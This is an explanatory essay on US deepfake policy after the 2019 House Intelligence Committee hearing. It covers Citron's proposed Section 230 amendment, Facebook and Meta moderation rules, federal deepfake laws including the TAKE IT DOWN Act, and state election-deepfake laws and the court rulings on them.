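Citron would have left up the fake video in which Zuckerberg appears to say that he could control the future. He never said so, which makes the video an impersonation of the kind her default rule covers. But she saw it as satire, and thought it contributed to the argument about Facebook's handling of the Pelosi clip. A reviewer applying her rule therefore has to consider how people will take a video as well as what it shows.

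By that test, her two answers are consistent. Watts remarked that nobody really believed Zuckerberg could control the future, whereas most of the comments that Facebook displayed prominently under the Pelosi clip treated it as real. Himes's example is harder to judge, because a magazine could publish a fake as an obvious joke and a hostile government could repost it without any sign that it was one. Under Citron's rule, a platform would presumably keep the first post and remove the second, but it might not see the difference until many people had been fooled.

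Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, asked who would build the filter. He said that platforms mostly banned conservatives and left up doctored videos of Republicans. Citron replied that ideology should play no part and that the question was whether an impersonation harmed somebody's reputation. Jack Clark suggested open technical standards, written mainly by academics, that other scientists could check. Such standards could help determine whether somebody had altered a video, but they would help much less in deciding whether it was satire, where a reviewer's politics are more likely to matter.

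Representative Denny Heck asked who should be responsible for labelling fakes. Citron thought the creator should be, as with the disclosure rules for political advertisements, but she agreed with Heck that American law couldn't reach a creator abroad.

### Section 230 and reasonable moderation

Schiff asked Citron whether it was time to end the platforms' immunity. Under Section 230, a person defamed in a video can sue whoever made it, but usually not the site that hosts it. A companion clause protects sites that choose to remove material. Citron said Congress had wanted to encourage filtering, but courts had interpreted the immunity so broadly that it covered sites with no moderation, and even sites that encouraged abuse.

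Citron was thinking of victims with far less power than Pelosi. In April 2018 people in India circulated a deepfake sex video of the journalist Rana Ayyub, along with her home address. Ayyub received rape threats and withdrew from online platforms for several months. When a search for somebody's name brings up a video like that, Citron said, "it is their CV". Detection doesn't help much in such cases, because a site may refuse to remove a video even when everyone involved knows it is fake.

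She proposed adding a few words to the statute. Under the law, as she paraphrased it, no online service shall be treated as the speaker or publisher of someone else's content. She would limit that protection to a service "that engages in reasonable content moderation practices". A court would consider the platform's approach as a whole, so a platform would not lose its immunity because of one bad decision.

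Nunes objected that everything then depended on the meaning of "reasonable". Citron answered that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, was good at deciding what is reasonable. Negligence cases depend on whether somebody took reasonable care, and courts decide them without a complete list of precautions. She said the law often starts with no liability to protect a young industry, overreacts with strict liability, and then settles on negligence. Courts could also draw on about ten years of content moderation practice, and she had advised Twitter and Facebook throughout that time.

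Representative Peter Welch thought Danielle Citron wanted platforms to be treated as publishers. She corrected him, since publishers would be strictly liable for defamation, however careful they had been. She wanted platforms with reasonable practices to keep their immunity, and said those practices might be the ones "they use right now". Doermann doubted that the old editorial model could return, and Clark expected people to build new platforms to evade the rules.

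As Citron's correction shows, her amendment might have changed little for the Pelosi clip. Facebook had reviewers, fact-checkers and labels, so it would probably have kept its immunity even though it left the clip up. Losing the immunity would only have allowed a lawsuit, and Pelosi would still have had to prove defamation, which is hard for a public official. Citron thought the clip should come down, but this was in effect advice to platforms, as the legal condition mainly threatened sites that ignored or invited abuse.

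A week later, the technology blog Techdirt attacked the proposal in *Congress Now Creating A Moral Panic Around Deepfakes*. It asked "'Reasonable' to whom?" and doubted that Congress could impose moderation standards without violating the First Amendment. It also saw no evidence yet of lasting harm from deepfakes that would justify changing a law as important as Section 230. It objected most sharply to the claim in Citron's *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019) that Section 230 "leaves platforms with no incentive to address destructive deep-fake content". Techdirt called this "just bonkers", because YouTube and Facebook had both acted without any threat of liability.

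Techdirt was right about Citron's sentence, but she went on to qualify it. She acknowledged that market pressure and morals were enough for some platforms but argued that they were not always enough. Techdirt also asked whether a reasonable policy would forbid a comic deepfake in which the actor Bill Hader turns into Arnold Schwarzenegger. In her testimony, Citron said that the law should not ban parody and satire.

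The objection that the standard is vague is stronger. Courts clarify a negligence standard by deciding lawsuits, and the first defendants bear the legal costs. Facebook can afford them, but a small forum may find it cheaper to delete anything that draws a complaint, including satire. Techdirt added that Wikipedia, Reddit and Dropbox work nothing like Facebook. Citron's standard could allow for such differences, but a site would not know in advance whether a court would accept its choices. Her answer to Nunes makes a good case that courts can apply the standard, but sites would still have an incentive to delete too much.

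### What the platforms did next

None of the large platforms testified on 13 June. Schiff wrote to the heads of Facebook, Twitter and Google on 15 July. All three companies replied that they were considering new policies, according to Kern's *Facebook, Google, Twitter Detail How to Address Deepfake Videos*. Facebook said it had consulted more than 50 experts.

*Social media companies consider deepfake policy changes after Pelosi video*, in The Hill, gives the view counts from Twitter's reply. The slowed clip that Twitter had found on its site had 797 views by 31 July, not counting copies that users had deleted, such as Rudy Giuliani's. The montage of Pelosi stumbling over her words, which Trump had tweeted, had about 6.37 million. Still, the montage drew the large audience on Twitter, and a ban on deepfakes would not cover it.

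Facebook announced such a ban on 6 January 2020. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces the wording. Facebook would remove a video only if it met both of these conditions:

- Somebody had edited or synthesised it in ways that an average person wouldn't notice and that would probably mislead viewers into thinking the subject had said words they did not say.
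- It was the product of AI or machine learning that merged, replaced or superimposed content to make the video look authentic.

The Pelosi clip met neither condition, because Pelosi had said every word and slowing the footage had not required AI. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, confirmed to a House subcommittee that week that the company would not remove it under the new rule. Fox Business' *Facebook wouldn't take down edited Nancy Pelosi video under new 'deepfake' rules* linked this to the exemption for satire, but the clip did not need an exemption because the rule did not cover it.

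Hany Farid, the forensics expert whose work Schiff had shown at the hearing, told Quartz that the policy was "too narrowly construed" and asked why Facebook did not address misleading videos in general. Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* quotes Facebook's defence that videos it removed would still be available elsewhere, whereas a label gave people context. That is a reasonable argument for labels, but it doesn't explain why Facebook would remove a deepfake and only label an equally misleading cheapfake.

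In August 2020, Facebook users shared another doctored video of Pelosi nearly 80,000 times. Somebody had slowed and cut footage of a news conference from that May, again making her look impaired. Facebook labelled it "partly false" and limited its distribution, according to CBS News' *Another doctored video of Nancy Pelosi goes viral on Facebook*. TikTok, where the clip seems to have started, removed it. Watts had warned the committee that manipulators would go to the most permissive platform, and he and Clark had both wanted the companies to agree on common standards.

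Meta's rules have since moved away from removal. By late 2025, according to the Oversight Board in the Duterte case, Meta removed political misinformation only if it risked imminent physical harm or interfered with voting or a census. Meta could apply a "High-Risk" label to a realistic video likely to deceive the public on an important matter, whether it was altered with AI or by other means. The label warns people who try to share the video but doesn't reduce its reach. Meta has also replaced its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes, which users write. If somebody posted the Pelosi clip on Facebook today, American fact-checkers could no longer trigger the limits that Facebook applied in 2019.

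Meta has recently become stricter about AI content. After the Haifa case, the Oversight Board asked for separate rules for AI-generated material, which Meta declined on 8 May 2026. Meta said it had partly implemented the recommendations on provenance and detection, but Mansour replied for the Board in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that partial implementation was not good enough. On 2 December, Meta announced that Facebook and Instagram would limit the reach of unlabelled, realistic AI-generated posts (Bell, 2026, *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*). The platforms will also stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule.

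This gives creators a reason to disclose their use of AI, which Heck had found missing in 2019. But *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the penalty applies only when Meta detects the undisclosed AI. It therefore depends on the general detector that Doermann did not have. The penalty probably wouldn't apply to a video slowed down in ordinary editing software.

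## The laws that followed, from 2019 to 2026

In the seven years after the hearing, Congress passed several laws on deepfakes, but almost all only required federal agencies to study the technology. The main exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images. Some states restricted election deepfakes, but a federal judge has since struck down two of California's laws.

### The bill introduced the day before the hearing

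Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, H.R. 3230, on 12 June 2019. According to BillTrack50's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act*, the bill would have required anyone who made a deepfake for online distribution to add a digital watermark and clearly disclose the alteration. A video would have needed both a spoken statement and a written one that stayed on screen.

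Makers who left out the disclosure could have faced up to five years in prison if they meant, for example, to humiliate somebody with sexual content or incite violence. They could also have faced civil penalties of up to $150,000 per fake. Victims could have sued for compensation, as *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy* explains.

All 29 sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act*. The bill went to a subcommittee on 28 June 2019 and died there when that Congress ended. Clarke reintroduced it in 2021 as H.R. 2395, with the same official purpose, "to combat the spread of disinformation" (U.S. House of Representatives' *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2021)). In September 2023 she and Glenn Ivey of Maryland introduced a third version, H.R. 5586, which also called for provenance technology but expired as well.

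The bill had the weakness Denny Heck saw in labels generally, because American law couldn't reach creators abroad. It would have helped most against creators in the United States whom prosecutors could identify.

### Reports, research and a prize

Adam Schiff introduced his committee's annual intelligence bill, H.R. 3494, on 26 June 2019, thirteen days after the hearing. It already contained a prize competition for deepfake detection. The committee's report, *Damon Paul Nelson and Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act* (2019), describes the prize as a way to stimulate technology that automatically detects altered media. The House passed the bill on 17 July.

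A second provision, a reporting duty, began outside the committee's draft. Representative Stephanie Murphy of Florida offered an amendment with the same heading and opening as the duty that later became law (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–22*). After the House and Senate intelligence committees negotiated a final text, Congress put the intelligence act inside the larger defence act for fiscal 2020. President Trump signed the defence act on 20 December 2019. WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019) gives the votes as 377–48 in the House and 86–8 in the Senate.

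The documents don't show that the hearing led to the law, though the timing suggests it might have. In the floor speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Damon Paul Nelson and Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act* (2019), Schiff said only that "many have sounded alarms" about deepfakes and didn't mention the hearing. The law does resemble what two witnesses requested. Jack Clark wanted the government to measure the technology's progress, and Clint Watts said the most pressing need was intelligence on adversaries able to use deepfakes. But the committee may have had the prize in mind before either of them spoke.

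Section 5709 of the defence act, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*, gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to report to the two intelligence committees. The report had to assess China's and Russia's deepfake capabilities and list the government bodies there that supported the work. It also had to explain how quickly and confidently American agencies could recognise a fake, which is close to what Jim Himes had asked David Doermann.

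The same section requires the director to notify the committees whenever there is credible information that a foreign entity is aiming machine-made media or text at American elections, and the director can attribute the effort to a foreign government, group or person. This duty wouldn't cover the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, because an American consultant was behind it, or the staged Bucks County video, which came from Russia but didn't use machine learning.

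Section 5724 created the prize. C4ISRNET's *A new $5M competition to help the Pentagon detect deepfakes* (2019) reports that Congress put the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, in charge of the competition and authorised up to $5 million in cash prizes.

Congress passed the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act*, or IOGAN Act, in 2020. A generative adversarial network is a pair of programs trained against each other. One produces fakes, the other tries to spot them, and both improve. The act requires the National Science Foundation to support research on detection, watermarks and how people respond to fakes, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support work on measurements and standards. It also gave the two agencies a year to report on whether they could cooperate with private companies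 on detection.

The IOGAN Act specifies no funding amount and does not restrict the use of deepfakes. Congress foresaw that techniques other than generative adversarial networks would produce deepfakes, and it wrote the research duties broadly enough to cover them. That was sensible, since most leading image generators later moved to a different method.

The defence act for fiscal 2021, enacted on 1 January 2021, added two more studies. Section 9004 requires the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress on digital forgeries every year for five years, according to AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004*. Senator Rob Portman had proposed a similar yearly report in July 2019 in the U.S. Senate's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019*. Section 589F requires the Defense Department to study how foreign actors could use fake media of service members and their families. Watts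 had warned the committee that troops and diplomats abroad would be prime targets.

It is harder to establish what these laws produced, because the intelligence report and the IOGAN report were intended for congressional committees and neither law requires anyone to publish them. Congress removed the 2019 law's requirement for yearly updates to the intelligence report on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The duty to notify the committees of foreign election fakes remains.

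### A memo to members of the House

Watts had also asked Congress to prohibit elected officials and government agencies from making and distributing false, manipulated content. The closest response in the House came on 28 January 2020, when its Ethics Committee warned members and staff in a memo that posting deepfakes or other distortions intended to mislead the public could violate the House's Code of Official Conduct. The committee also expected them to make reasonable efforts to check media before sharing it.

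The memo covers ordinary editing as well as AI, so it would apply to a clip like the slowed Pelosi video. It also recognises members' right to use parody and satire. But it falls well short of what Watts wanted, because it is guidance on an existing code, doesn't bind senators or party committees, and leaves enforcement to a committee of members' colleagues. Steve Scalise's team added words to Ady Barkan's question only seven months after the memo.

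### Rana Ayyub's case and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Danielle Citron used most of her opening statement to discuss harm to private people. Her main example was a deepfake sex video of Rana Ayyub, who investigates government corruption and the persecution of religious minorities in India and was used to threats. The video appeared after Ayyub published a provocative article. Within a day, Citron said, it was on every social media site and, through WhatsApp, on "millions of phones in India". The next day, posts claimed that Ayyub was available for sex. The attack left her unable to work.

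Heck asked whether this would have been a crime in the United States. According to the hearing transcript, Citron said it might count as cyberstalking, but those laws require repeated conduct by the same person. In an online mob, one person posts the picture, another posts the address and a third adds the words "I am available". Heck concluded that the person who started it would probably escape prosecution, and Citron agreed. A victim could sue for defamation or emotional distress, but lawsuits are expensive and someone has to find the creator first.

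Five years after the hearing, a House Oversight subcommittee noted in *Filling Legal Gaps and Bolstering Enforcement Can Help Combat Harmful Deepfakes* (2024) that existing laws still generally dealt with intimate images of actual people and not with realistic forgeries. Some states had already acted in 2019. California passed AB 602, which lets people sue over sexual deepfakes, and Virginia extended its criminal law to cover them.

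Congress answered Heck's question with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, S. 146, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Senate had passed it without objection and the House by 409 to 2. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is genuine or a "digital forgery". A forgery must look real to a reasonable person. If it shows an adult, prosecutors also have to prove that:

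- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or did cause it, including harm to the person's mind, finances or reputation.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is a separate offence. The act doesn't require a course of conduct, so the first person to post a video like Ayyub's in the United States could now face prosecution, as could people who knowingly repost it. A creator abroad would still be hard to prosecute.

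The second part of the act has been in force since 19 May 2026. Platforms that mainly host users' content must give people a way to report such images. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties and can seek more than $50,000 per violation. If a platform ignores a victim's request, the victim can complain to the commission but can't sue under the act.

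Prosecutors began using the criminal provisions first. In 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty to charges that included publishing digital forgeries, in what prosecutors believed was the first conviction under the act. The removal duty is about half a year old, so it is too early to judge how often platforms miss the deadline or remove the wrong material.

Most objections concern that removal duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that 48 hours leaves little time to check a request and that the act has no real penalty for false ones. A platform may be fined for keeping an unlawful image but is not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith, so a cautious company will delete when in doubt. Trump gave critics another reason to worry in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

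The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, whose vice president at the time of the hearing was Citron, had campaigned for years to create a federal crime. It welcomed the new offences but opposed the removal provision as open to misuse, a serious objection from people who work with victims. Still, Citron had told the committee that some platforms refused to take down sexual deepfakes, and the criminal provisions alone would have left such videos online while a case went through the courts.

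The act is also hard to apply to private messaging. It exempts email but doesn't mention encrypted messages, which the company carrying them can't read. Ayyub's video spread largely on WhatsApp, so a removal duty that worked only on public sites would have missed much of the damage.

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims the right to sue that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. They could claim $150,000 from people who knowingly made or shared sexual forgeries of them, or $250,000 if the case involved stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026 and sent it to the House. To collect damages, victims would still have to find a defendant who can pay, as Citron warned about existing civil claims.

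### Falsehoods and the First Amendment

Election deepfakes are harder to ban because American law gives political speech its strongest protection. When Heck asked Citron how a ban on fakes could fit with that protection, she cited *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a local water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made his lie a crime.

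Four justices held that a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. A law that punishes speech for its content must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The four justices thought the public could answer Alvarez's lie by telling the truth. Two more justices applied a less demanding test and reached the same result.

The decision still allows laws against falsehoods that cause specific legal harm, such as fraud and defamation. A public official can win a defamation case by proving "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Citron thought a law against harmful impersonations could also be allowed. For an election law, the question is whether damage to a candidate's chances is this kind of harm or just a common aim of political speech.

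### State election laws and the courts

Texas acted first, passing SB 751 in May 2019, before the hearing. The law took effect on 1 September and made it a crime to create a deceptive deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The penalty is up to a year in jail. The law covers only video, so it wouldn't apply to a cloned voice on the telephone.

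California's AB 730, signed in October 2019, covered images, audio and video in the last 60 days before an election. Candidates could ask a court to stop the distribution of deceptive media and award damages. The law exempted satire and media with a clear disclosure. It applied to any deliberate manipulation that gave viewers a fundamentally different impression of a candidate, so a clip like the one of Pelosi could have qualified even if no AI was used.

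In September 2024, California adopted stricter laws. AB 2839 covered deceptive media about candidates, election officials and voting equipment, starting 120 days before an election, and required parody to carry a label. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content that users reported.

Christopher Kohls sued at once. He had made a parody advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire", and Governor Gavin Newsom had said that such a video should be illegal. X, the platform formerly called Twitter, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later joined the litigation. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez decided the fate of the two laws on different grounds:

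| California law | Ruling | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2839, on people who distribute deceptive media | Mostly blocked in October 2024, struck down in August 2025 | First Amendment |
| AB 2655, on large platforms | Struck down in August 2025 | Section 230 |

Mendez accepted that California had a strong interest in fair elections but called most of AB 2839 "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law covered any media likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, which went far beyond defamation. As in *Alvarez*, the judge thought people could answer false speech with more speech. The law also burdened satire, which Himes had worried about in 2019. It required a parody label as large as the biggest text in the video, and on Kohls's video the label would have filled the screen.

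The ruling is persuasive about parody but less so about a fake released the night before a vote, when a candidate has no time to answer. A narrower law, limited to the last days of a campaign and to words a candidate plainly never said, might survive. The AB 2655 ruling doesn't help settle that question because Mendez found that federal law shields platforms from this kind of responsibility for users' posts, so he didn't need to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

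Minnesota's law has lasted longer, mostly for procedural reasons. It criminalizes spreading a realistic deepfake shortly before an election without the subject's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked a federal court to block it. Judge Laura Provinzino refused in January 2025, finding that Kohls faced no real threat of prosecution because he labelled his videos as parody, and that Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. An appeals court agreed, but neither court decided whether the law was constitutional.

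In the same case, the state's expert on misinformation, Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, used ChatGPT to help draft a statement about the dangers of deepfakes, and the statement cited articles that didn't exist. Provinzino excluded it. X filed its own challenge in April 2025, arguing that the Minnesota law violates the First Amendment and Section 230.

Older laws have had mixed success too. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer $6 million over the New Hampshire calls because they displayed a false caller number. The rule against false caller numbers would not have covered the same recording posted online. A state jury later acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

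### The federal election bills

Congress has considered election deepfakes several times since 2019. In Vote Smart's *Stopping Harmful Interference in Elections for A Lasting Democracy Act*, Representative Stephen Lynch presents an amendment that would set criminal and civil penalties for malicious deepfakes in federal elections and exempt satire. The House passed the underlying bill in October 2019, but the Senate never did.

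The New Hampshire calls revived the effort. Speakers at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2024 cited them as evidence that the threat had arrived. That May, the Senate Rules Committee approved two bills. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban materially deceptive AI media of federal candidates, and the other bill dealt with labels for political advertisements. Neither got a vote in the full Senate. The sponsors reintroduced the ban in 2025. It would have to meet the same First Amendment test as California's law.

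The Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI in September 2024, saying that an existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applies regardless of the technology used. In April 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee proposed the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act*, which would require AI-made audio and video in general to be labeled. Clarke had taken a similar approach seven years earlier.

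### Section 230 in December 2026

Section 230 still doesn't contain the reasonable moderation condition that Citron proposed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not amend it, but created a separate duty to remove nonconsensual intimate images. A platform that hosts an election deepfake therefore has much the same protection from lawsuits as Facebook had when it left the Pelosi clip up.

The Deepfake Liability Act, H.R. 6334, would enact part of the idea Citron described in 2019 by making a platform's immunity depend on whether it takes reasonable steps against cyberstalking and intimate deepfakes. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 1 December 2025, and PolicySoup's *Deepfake Liability Act* lists it as still with the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill is narrower than Citron's idea and would not address a fake of a politician giving a speech.
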